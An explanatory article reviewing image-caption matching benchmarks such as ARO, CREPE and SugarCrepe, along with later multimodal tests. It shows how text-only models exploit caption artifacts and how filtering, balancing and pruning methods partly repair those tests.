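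## Did filtering repair tests that match captions to images?

Filtering only partly repaired these tests. It removed the two cues that researchers had measured, but two years later a model that never saw the images could still pick the true caption about 82% of the time.

In these tests, a model sees an image and must choose between its true caption and one or more altered copies. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a suite of more than 50,000 items. Most of its wrong captions swap two parts of the true one, so "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". In the other items, the model must find the original caption among four scrambled versions. *CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) also added negations and replaced words, changing "a grill on top of the porch" to "a grill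 underneath the porch".

Both teams mainly tested CLIP and similar models. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image $I$ into a list of numbers $f(I)$ and one that does the same for a text $T$. It chooses the caption whose list points in the direction closest to the image's:

$$\text{similarity}(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

CLIP learned by matching each web image to its own caption among many unrelated ones. Spotting the words "horse" and "grass" is usually enough, so the training does little to teach CLIP that the horse is eating the grass and not the reverse. CLIP scored 62%, compared with 50% for guessing, on ARO's attribute items, which pair captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door".

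Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained CLIP further with altered captions as wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on the attribute items. On scrambled captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%.

### Choosing captions without the image

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, noticed that many of the wrong captions read badly. Some are absurd, like the grass eating the horse, and others are barely English, like "Right has word another word". The researchers gave the captions to two text-only models: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. Each model simply chose the caption it scored highest. This table compares them with the best of 17 CLIP models on each task, including three from another suite, VL-CheckList:

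| Task | Best CLIP model | Vera | Grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced words | 27.6% | 43.7% | 18.2% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 32.7% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
| CREPE, negation | 31.3% | 66.2% | 9.8% |
| ARO, relations | 53.9% | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| ARO, attributes | 63.4% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| ARO, scrambled COCO captions | 44.9% | 59.8% | 74.3% |
| ARO, scrambled Flickr captions | 52.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
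| VL-CheckList, objects | 87.9% | 82.5% | 58.0% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 70.4% | 74.0% | 52.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 77.0% | 85.7% | 68.5% |

Vera outscored every CLIP model on nine of the ten tasks without access to the images. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the caption with the image.

The low CLIP scores still support the original finding that CLIP has trouble with word order, because a model that exploited the badly written captions would have scored higher. The cues give much more reason to doubt NegCLIP's gains, since NegCLIP trained on captions made by similar rules and could have learned to recognize captions of that kind.

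### How SugarCrepe balances two cues

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement called SugarCrepe from COCO photos and their captions, in three stages.

The researchers first had ChatGPT write the wrong captions and told it to keep them grammatical and sensible. For "Two adult bears play fight in the water", the old rules had produced "Two adult bears play fight in the soda". ChatGPT wrote "A flock of ducks play fight in the water". ChatGPT replaced and swapped words, and also added details, such as a robot toy beside a teddy bear and a stuffed fish. The researchers left out scrambled and negated captions because they saw no way to remove the cues from them.

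People then checked the new captions against the photos. If a caption mentions a man and a child on a sofa, changing "child" to "girl" may leave it true.

The last stage used the two text-only models. For each item, the researchers subtracted the wrong caption's score from the true caption's score, once for plausibility and once for grammar. A positive gap means the model scored the true caption higher. They then placed the items on a 100-by-100 grid, with one gap on each axis running from −1 to 1, so each cell was 0.02 wide. If a cell held more items than its mirror image on the other side of zero, they randomly discarded the surplus.

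Here is how it would treat seven items, with invented gaps:

| Item | Plausibility gap | Grammar gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | +0.11 | Shares a cell with 2 and 3; one of the three stays |
| 2 | +0.32 | +0.11 | As above |
| 3 | +0.31 | +0.12 | As above |
| 4 | −0.31 | −0.11 | Stays, as the only item opposite 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | +0.05 | −0.21 | Stays, opposite 6 |
| 6 | −0.05 | +0.21 | Stays, opposite 5 |
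| 7 | +0.45 | +0.03 | Goes, because its mirror cell is empty |

Before this step, each text-only model picks the true caption in five of the seven items. Afterwards, each picks it in two of the remaining four, which is chance. Combining the models doesn't help, because any weighted sum of the two gaps has opposite signs in opposite cells.

AFLite deletes the items its classifiers predict best. The grid method keeps one easy item for each hard item in the opposite grid cell, so it should raise the share of mislabelled items less than AFLite does.

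SugarCrepe has 7,512 items. Vera and the grammar checker score between 49% and 50% on every part of it. The filtering method nearly guarantees these scores, so they don't show whether other cues remain. People score between 97% and 100%.

### Smaller gains from training

To compare the old and new tests fairly, Hsieh and colleagues applied the ARO and CREPE rules to COCO captions. They trained CLIP further on ordinary COCO captions, and trained NegCLIP versions on COCO with one kind of rule-made wrong caption each. The table shows each NegCLIP version on the kind of caption it trained on and on the closest part of SugarCrepe:

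| Change to the caption | Rule-made test: CLIP | Rule-made test: NegCLIP | SugarCrepe: CLIP | SugarCrepe: NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Swapping | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Negating (old), adding (new) | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

On replaced words, the gain shrank from 17 points to 3.5. CLIP's higher starting score on SugarCrepe left less room for improvement, but that explains little of the difference, because NegCLIP closed 96% of the gap between CLIP and people on the old test and only 25% on the new one. For swapped words, the figures are 82% and 19%. The last row is a less fair comparison, because learning about "no" and "not" doesn't necessarily help a model notice an extra robot toy.

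Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had learned to exploit the artifacts. That is the most likely explanation for much of the lost gain, but NegCLIP may also have learned real distinctions that apply mainly to the kinds of change it saw in training.

A later version of the test, SugarCrepe++, has two true captions for each image, and a model must score both above the wrong one. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that models trained on specially made wrong captions do substantially worse there. Some drop is expected, since two comparisons are harder to get right than one.

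### Cues that survived the repair

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 tests of this kind, including SugarCrepe. They used a text-only language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, to choose the more probable caption. They scored each caption both by its total log probability, which favors short captions, and by its average per token. They also trained a small caption-writing model, BlindCap, on web captions and then on COCO captions. These are the results on SugarCrepe, with the version of BlindCap that trained only on text:

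| Change to the caption | CLIP, with image | Llama, total | Llama, per token | BlindCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute added | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 99.2% |
| Object added | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 98.1% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 81.7% |
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 71.1% |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
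| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 82.3% |

Length is the most obvious cue. In 2,754 of SugarCrepe's 7,512 items, the wrong caption adds something to the correct one, which nearly always makes it longer. A model could do very well on these items by choosing the shorter caption.

Llama's per-token average of 52.5% combines very uneven scores across item types. On added objects it scored 16.3%, so reversing its choices would give 83.7%. A text-only model's score suggests that a cue is gone only if it is near 50% on each type of item, not just on average.

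Another cue is the source of the captions. People wrote the true ones for COCO and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a model that has learned the style of COCO captions has an advantage. BlindCap averaged 78.8% before it was trained on COCO. The extra training helped most on replaced objects, where its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.1%. CLIP still did much better than BlindCap on those items, which is good evidence that CLIP used the image there.

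The same problem affects other image-caption suites. A text-only model beat CLIP by 1.4 points on VALSE and by 7.6 points on VL-CheckList.

### Why balancing two cues left others

The grid method makes the number of items with gaps $(g_1,g_2)$ equal to the number with gaps $(-g_1,-g_2)$, but it doesn't constrain a third feature such as length. In the invented example, the wrong caption could be longer in all four surviving items. Vera and the grammar checker would then each score 50%, and a rule that chose the shorter caption would score 100%.

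Models closely related to the grammar checker detected cues that it had missed. Udandarao and colleagues tested two models from the same family, trained for other tasks, which averaged 67.8% and 68.5% on SugarCrepe, compared with 52.7% for the grammar checker. A different language model, Flan-T5-XL, scored 79.5%.

Adding more cues to the grid soon becomes impractical. Two cues with 100 divisions each give 10,000 cells, which is more than the number of items in SugarCrepe, and three cues give a million. The cell opposite most items would then be empty, so the method would discard those items. Coarser cells would keep more items but balance each cue less exactly. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had dealt with only two cues and that others might remain.

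Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and wrong captions from the same source, using several of each, and testing images and captions in both directions, as Winoground does. Each of Winoground's 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words, and each caption matches a different image. A model that ignores the images will choose the same caption both times, so it can never match both images correctly. This design solves the problem of text cues much more directly than filtering does, but suitable pairs of images are hard to find. Hsieh and colleagues note that some Winoground items also require common sense or spotting details that are very hard to see.

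### Newer models and newer tests

SugarCrepe scores have risen a lot since CLIP. In *MLLMCLIP*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multimodal language models an image and both captions and asked which caption was correct. Models with about two billion parameters scored between 92% and 94.5%, averaged over both caption orders. The best model scored about 12 points above BlindCap, so it must have solved many items that BlindCap could not, probably because it could see the image. Running the same models without images would be a better check.

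Some newer tests use only part of the SugarCrepe approach. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, considered the full three-stage process unworkable for a test with hundreds of thousands of captions. They had a language model replace one detail at a time, then checked whether the true and wrong captions differed in perplexity. Replacing details avoids the worst of the length problem, but the perplexity check covers only one other cue.

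Wrong answers that models can rule out without seeing the image have also returned. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, generated three-choice questions by rule, with no human check. Some ask how a man and his pants are related and offer wrong answers such as "the pants are wearing the man." Six models scored between 66% and 95% on 500 such questions when they saw only a gray rectangle. With one of the two prompts, all six scored higher with the rectangle than with the real image, some slightly and others clearly.

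Chodavarapu's study also partly supports training on wrong answers. After training on the test's questions, three models improved by 3.2, 6.0 and 23.1 points on spatial questions from a separate test, CV-Bench. Control experiments showed that most of this gain required spatial questions in the training data, so the models had learned something more specific than how to answer multiple-choice questions.

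### Training a text-only model on the test itself

A text-only model can miss a cue simply because it has never seen the test's questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose giving it that chance. Their Test-set Stress-Test extends the hypothesis-only baselines used for inference data:

1. Split the test's questions into five parts at random.
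2. Train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, and repeat until every part has been the fifth.
4. Compare the result with the same model's score before training.

They applied this to tests with questions about images or videos. VSI-Bench, for example, has questions about distances and about the sizes and positions of objects in videos of rooms. The text-only model was Qwen2 with seven billion parameters. Its score was the average probability it assigned to the right option or, for numerical answers, a measure of how close its answer was to the correct one.

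| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two tests with the largest gains generate questions from templates, and their answers follow patterns. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2", and nearly all its dishwashers measure about 90 centimeters on their longest side. Memorizing particular rooms doesn't explain the gain, which was still 17.0 points when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same part of the data.

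Ordinary models aren't trained on the test's answers, so 42.7 doesn't estimate how well they would do without the video. But training on questions from the same templates can teach them the same patterns. After training on 10,000 such questions, the video model LLaVA-Video-7B gained 20.4 points on VSI-Bench with the video and 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the score with video could easily mistake most of that gain for better vision.

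In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the public training questions of a chest X-ray test. The model saw no X-rays, yet on the held-out questions it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### What pruning gained and what it cost

The stress test also scores each question by how well the text-only model answered it. Brown and colleagues can then remove the highest-scoring questions and score the rest again, much as AFLite does. For VSI-Bench, they replaced the language model with a simpler one that used features such as an object's usual size. They also pruned the benchmark by hand, with separate rules for each type of question, such as removing objects close to the average size for their category.

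They judged the results by the vision advantage, a model's score with the video minus its score without it. These are the figures for LLaVA-Video-7B after its extra training:

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions | With video | Without video | Vision advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Pruned with hand-written rules | 2,362 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Pruned automatically, by question type | 2,360 to 2,362 | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
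| Pruned at random | 2,362 | – | – | 12.4 |

The comparison with random removal shows that the improvement came from which questions were removed, not from the test being smaller. Automatic pruning produced about half as much improvement as the hand-written rules. A milder automatic version, which removed 19.5% of the questions without balancing their types, left the advantage at 12.4.

The improvement also varied between models. With the hand-written rules, the advantage grew by 6.8 and 2.2 points for two other models, but changed by less than a point for the remaining four. The models with the largest increases had scored highest without the video, as one would expect if they had learned the most patterns.

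The hand-written rules removed 54% of the questions, and many of those were still useful. Seeing the video raised the score by 12.4 points on the original 5,130 questions, or about 636 correct answers, and by 16.7 points on the 2,362 questions that remained, or about 394. The other 242 correct answers came from the 2,768 deleted questions, so the video must have raised the score on those by almost nine points. With fewer than half the questions left, the random error in a model's score is also nearly 50% larger.

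Pruning also changed what the test covers. The rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Bowman and Dahl warned about this loss of coverage, so Brown and colleagues offer the pruned version as a separate test. They did not repeat the stress test on the pruned version, so it may contain new patterns.

On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge with images, the effect of pruning was within the range produced by removing questions at random. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions, out of 900, on which training had helped the text-only model most. The vision advantage of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 trials that each removed 100 random questions, the advantage ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

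This result is not very informative, because the same model's advantage hardly changed on the pruned VSI-Bench either. But it is consistent with the stress test, in which there was almost nothing to learn from MMMU's other questions. Neither result shows that MMMU requires images. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without them, probably from general knowledge, and *MMGist* (2026) reports 51.2% for five newer models.

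To remove questions like these, test makers have to find out which ones models can answer without the image. MMStar's makers rejected questions that language models answered correctly from the text, then chose the final 1,500 by hand. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three newer models on MMStar with and without images. On 20.2% of the questions, the models were no more accurate on average with the image than without it, but 17.0% would be expected by chance. There were only 26 questions that all three answered correctly without the image. MMStar's filter therefore seems to have worked fairly well, though 26 may be an underestimate, because one of the models gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when it had no image.
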